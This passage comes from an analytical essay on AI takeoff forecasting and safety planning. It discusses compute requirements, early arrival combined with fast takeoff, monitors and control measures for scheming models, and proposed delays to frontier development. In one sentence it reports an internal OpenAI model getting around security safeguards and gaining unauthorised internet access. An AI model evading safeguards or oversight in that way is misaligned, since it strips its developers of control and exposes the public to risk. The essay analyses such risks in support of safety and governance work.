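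Repeated observations could eventually test the curve. If the Remote Labor Index were a fair sample of the economy, its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months should have taken about 2.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute on Davidson's curve, but effective compute probably grew by about 1.1 orders of magnitude. Either the curve is too flat, the test became easier to pass as the setup improved, or visual freelance work happened to be the next kind of work AI could automate. The last two are probably both true to some extent, and until somebody runs a fixed test on a representative sample of work, forecasters can't tell whether the curve is also too flat.

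### When training improves some skills much more than others

The concept of effective compute treats every improvement in training as equivalent to multiplying computing power by some factor. That was a fair approximation when developers mostly trained models to predict text, since a better model was usually better at nearly everything. Reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

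Suppose a round of reinforcement learning improves an AI's coding as much as 100 times the compute would have, but improves its negotiating only as much as twice the compute would have. Its effective compute has risen 100-fold for coding but only twofold for negotiating. A forecaster who measures both E and x on coding will get a consistent answer for coding but badly underestimate what the rest of the work requires. METR's November results roughly fit this pattern, with rapid gains on checkable tasks and much weaker performance on tasks that need judgement.

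Even on checkable tasks, the time-horizon scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who converted time horizons into effective compute at a constant rate would have overestimated progress between three and 30 minutes.

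Reinforcement learning may also have temporarily sped up the growth of time horizons. While it was a small part of the cost of training, developers could increase it much faster than their total computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, found horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Growth hadn't slowed by November, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. If it does slow, forecasters who counted the temporary speedup as ordinary algorithmic progress will expect full automation too soon.

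The 2025 update acknowledged most of this. It suggested that reasoning models might have raised algorithmic progress from threefold a year to tenfold or more, and that algorithms might not act as a simple multiplier on computing power. Its estimate of o1's effective compute has a related problem, because a model's price reflects what it costs to run, but a reasoning model's performance also depends on how long it reasons. The Remote Labor Index has the same ambiguity, since a score earned with 24 hours and $150 a project doesn't reflect training alone.

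### Once the starting point has passed

All this uncertainty about x matters for takeoff length as well. Until AI passes the 20% mark, raising the requirement can delay the start and the end of takeoff equally. Afterwards the start is a date in the past. If takeoff began at time t₂₀:

takeoff length = arrival date − t₂₀

Each year of delay in the arrival date then lengthens takeoff by a year, whatever the cause. Similarly, because the effective compute at the 20% mark is fixed, raising the requirement by one order of magnitude widens the gap by exactly one order of magnitude.

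Suppose AI passes the mark at the end of 2026 with 10³⁰ effective FLOP. The table shows what follows if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, and what follows if growth slows after 2030 to 0.4 orders of magnitude (about 2.5-fold) a year. Neither case includes AI's own contribution to that growth.

| Requirement | Steady growth: arrival | Steady growth: takeoff | Slower after 2030: arrival | Slower after 2030: takeoff |
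|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² | End of 2028 | 2 years | End of 2028 | 2 years |
| 10³⁴ | End of 2030 | 4 years | End of 2030 | 4 years |
| 10³⁶ | End of 2032 | 6 years | End of 2035 | 9 years |

Here the requirement has the largest possible effect on takeoff length, whereas it had no effect with steady growth and a fixed gap. The relationship is also far stronger than in Davidson's simulations.

This makes some long takeoffs easier to imagine. The update mentions a possible AI slump in 2026 or 2027, followed by a recovery years later when someone finds new algorithms or computing becomes cheap enough. If AI had already passed the 20% mark and full automation came in 2045, takeoff would officially have lasted almost two decades. Most of those years would have been uneventful, but the last part could still be very fast.

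Estimates of takeoff length also depend on when takeoff is thought to have begun. Someone who reads GDPval as evidence that AI passed 20% automation in 2025 and someone who thinks it will do so in 2028 will differ by three years on takeoff length, even if they agree on the arrival date and on everything AI will do before then.

AI has probably not passed the 20% mark for the whole economy yet, though the evidence doesn't rule it out. For AI research it probably has, if Cotra's estimate is even roughly right. If so, the takeoff in AI research has already started, and forecasting how long it will last only means forecasting when it will end. To forecast its speed separately, one has to measure from a level AI hasn't reached, such as the point where a laboratory could let AI choose its research projects.

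## Planning for early arrival combined with fast takeoff

If a low full-automation requirement makes both early arrival and fast takeoff more likely, someone who plans for each separately will underestimate the chance of getting both. Suppose the requirement is either low or high, with a 50% chance of each. The other probabilities in this table are also illustrative.

| | Early arrival | Fast takeoff | Both |
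|---|---|---|---|
| Low requirement | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| High requirement | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Overall | 40% | 40% | 22% |

For a given compute requirement, early arrival and fast takeoff are independent, so the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. The overall chances are the averages of the low and high rows. If two unrelated events each had a 40% chance, they would occur together only 16% of the time.

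The difference arises because early arrival is evidence that the compute requirement is low. If full automation comes early, the chance that the requirement is low rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of a fast takeoff rises from 40% to 55%. If it comes late, the chance of a fast takeoff falls to 30%.

This matters most for backup plans. Suppose one safety measure fails if AI arrives early, because it takes years to set up, and another fails if takeoff is fast, because researchers have to develop it while AI approaches human level. Each fails 40% of the time. A planner who treats the failures as independent expects both measures to fail 16% of the time, but both fail 22% of the time. When early arrival causes the first measure to fail, the second fails 55% of the time.

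The 55% is a forecast conditional on early arrival, and it doesn't measure the effect of hurrying AI development. Altman wrote in a 2023 essay on planning for AGI that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. That may well be right, but hurrying doesn't change how much compute full automation requires, so it makes a slow takeoff more likely only if it reduces the compute overhang.

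### What the combination takes away

In Davidson's simulations, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years with the higher range of requirements and 1.7 years with the lower one. If a serious warning sign appears halfway through, governments and companies have 17 months to respond in the first case and 10 in the second. They are also less prepared if AI arrives early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027. Governments would have adopted little AI by then, and there would be no binding international agreements on it.

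Researchers would also have less time to study systems that are nearly as capable as people. If they need six months to test a new model, find out what went wrong and correct it, they could do this six times in a three-year takeoff but only twice in a one-year takeoff. Forethought also says that the most promising safety methods use weaker, trusted models to watch and train stronger ones. These methods work less well if each new model is far more capable than the last trusted one.

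A fast takeoff would make it harder for rivals to catch up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a three-month lead has 1.8 times as much as its nearest rival. If it grows by five orders of magnitude a year, the same lead gives it 18 times as much. A large enough lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one country or company could impose its will on everyone else. In the Forethought analysis, one author guesses that the chance of some country gaining such an advantage is 90% if full automation of AI research comes in 2027, 75% if it comes in 2035 and 60% if it comes in 2045. A close race is also dangerous, because no company wants to be the one that slows down.

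### What to prepare and what to leave until later

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build AI by 2027 that could replace its top researchers, and wasn't willing to delay by more than three months. Hobbhahn assumed no breakthroughs in safety research and no major new laws or treaties.

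He thinks the company would have to do at least two things. It would have to protect its model weights, a trained model's parameters, so that nobody could steal them and the model couldn't copy itself elsewhere. It would also have to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research wasn't successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. That AI could then do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year.

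This plan leaves most safety research until takeoff, when a short delay is also more useful. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, a three-month delay allows two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace, compared with three months of progress if the delay comes before AI can help. But this only works if the AI is trustworthy and has enough chips.

A company could get those chips without delaying new capabilities by taking them from customers rather than from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the baseline version, moving customers' chips to safety research early in takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The benefit depends on how much extra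 safety research helps, which is very hard to know in advance.

Companies can't postpone security work in the same way. Hobbhahn thinks a company probably couldn't put all the strongest recommended protections in place within two or three years. Some of the protections it will need when AI automates research may take years to develop, so they will be ready only if someone starts on them before they seem urgent.

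He also wants companies to keep building models that write out their reasoning in language people can follow, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use and makes high-stakes use five times as expensive. Automated monitors could then check both the reasoning and the actions. He wants companies to develop controls that limit the damage a scheming model can do, in case its written reasoning is misleading or unreadable. He gives lower priority to long-term research into the fundamentals of safety, because it is too risky to rely on if only a few years are left.

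A reader objected that this plan leaves almost everything to the companies. A plan centred on governments would include briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies and deciding what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead. The 2025 update of Davidson's model similarly suggests having draft laws ready, because public alarm might give politicians a brief chance to pass them.

Any agreement to slow down also needs a way to catch cheating. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for capability research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Without such checks, a company could do forbidden research on unmonitored chips. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs these checks, even a rule that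 only delays a company's internal use of new models.

| Measure | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong security for model weights | Before takeoff | It takes years to build, and nobody can recall a stolen model |
| Audited reports on chip use | Before takeoff | Later agreements depend on them |
| Models with readable reasoning | Before takeoff | It depends on how developers design and train them |
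| Laws and emergency plans | Draft before, use during | Political support may come suddenly |
| Monitors and tests for scheming | Build before, update during | New models may behave in new ways |
| Most detailed safety research | During takeoff | AI may do it much faster than people |
| Moving chips to safety research | During takeoff | Companies already own the chips |

Even the work that can wait needs some preparation. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers might write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later, instead of doing more experiments themselves.

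### Whether to concentrate on the early scenario

The effort the early scenario deserves depends on its probability and on leverage, or how much good the effort would do if that scenario came true. Some people argue that early arrival has the most leverage because few others are preparing for it and the risk of AI takeover is higher. Forethought replies that later arrival gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the world is likely to do well afterwards.

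The two authors estimate that, if a takeover is avoided, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more with AI research fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. An early, fast takeoff makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power. They rate 2045 lower than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would be more likely to lead AI development by then. They say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

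Their advice depends on what someone can contribute. They think researchers and policy specialists who can start work now should probably concentrate on early scenarios, where they can reduce the risk more. They think funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. A slower takeoff would also give funders more time to pay for safety research by AI systems still under human control. For work on improving the future in other ways, they tentatively favour scenarios more than ten years away.

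Whether to prepare for early or late arrival depends on the probability of each as well as on leverage. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by two percentage points if arrival is early and by one point if it is late, and that success is worth 1.4 times as much in the late case. With the earlier example's 40% chance of early arrival, preparing for early arrival has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, almost the same as the 0.6 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.84 from preparing for late arrival.

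But if the work helps only in a slow takeoff, the link between arrival date and takeoff speed makes late arrival the better scenario to plan for. In the example, early arrival with a slow takeoff has an 18% chance, and late arrival with a slow takeoff has a 42% chance. The scores become 0.36 for early arrival and 0.59 for late arrival. Someone preparing for early arrival should therefore favour work that would also help in a fast takeoff.

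Few people have to commit entirely to one scenario. Work aimed at early arrival also trains researchers who can move on to other problems if AI comes later. Slow research isn't necessarily wasted if AI comes early, because AI could continue an unfinished project. A plan that changes whenever an impressive new model appears probably relies too much on one forecast date.

The 2025 update also warns against desperate measures, because a crunch time of two to three years would be long enough for good policies to pass. With that much time, a gamble that would make sense if only months were left could do harm.

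In the example, a gamble that helps only if AI arrives early and takeoff is fast has a 22% chance of helping. If it does harm in every other case, it is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than 3.5 times the harm. If the planner knew that AI would arrive early, a benefit slightly smaller than the harm would be enough. The case for such a gamble therefore depends heavily on how confident the planner is in early arrival, and the forecasts don't justify much confidence.

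### Buying time in November 2026

Preparation would be easier if developers slowed down. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development without stopping it. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

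As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed its own training in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

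The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than six weeks because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up an algorithmic overhang and gives it as a reason to delay the use of new models instead of their training.

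The loss could be this small if the January run fully catches up. Anthropic would then lose only the help the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks. If that help would have made progress 6% faster, the company would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The project's own figure comes from a much more detailed simulation.

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead while the world gained very little time.

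Readers of that post disagreed about what the delay meant. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capability work to safety and strengthening its security. The estimate of two to three days doesn't measure the value of those changes. Better security has to be in place before takeoff, so the six weeks could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

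### Slowing takeoff itself

The training delay happens once, but a waiting period applies to every new model. Amodei proposes that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first. A cap would limit the share of a company's computing power used for capability research. The table compares the estimated effects of different measures.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
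| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
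| 15% cap from January 2027 | Rapid AI-driven progress | About a year | AI Futures Project |

The waits delay the later milestone more than the earlier one, so they lengthen takeoff as well as postponing it. A 14-day wait adds about two weeks to the time between full automation of AI research and automation of nearly all white-collar work, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds a month and a half to three months. Lifland assumes that the wait applies throughout takeoff, and he stresses that his figures are medians of wide ranges.

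*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model, so its results aren't independent. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had earlier argued could greatly reduce the risk.

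Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude models between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case six waits would total 84 days.

A cap could slow progress much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), who made the one-year estimate, still think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a stricter, longer-lasting system. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap works immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

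The delay needed depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making them very small would take many years of slower development. He thinks a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement, since the US isn't that far ahead of China.

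A shorter slowdown by the US alone may be more feasible. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the important American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers. The argument holds only if export controls keep working and American companies aren't too divided to use their advantage.

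Slowing down might also be hard to reverse. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that a pause could end. Progress would then come only from gradual improvements in chips, and superintelligence might never arrive, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a two-week wait, during which companies can keep selling AI and building data centres.

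A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that such a company could pause capability research, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. Replying to Scott Alexander, he argues that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier than persuading them simply to pause, because they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needs predictable, verifiable limits instead of one-off decisions. In a fast takeoff, companies would have little time to find out whether their rivals were slowing down too, unless auditors were already checking how they used their chips.
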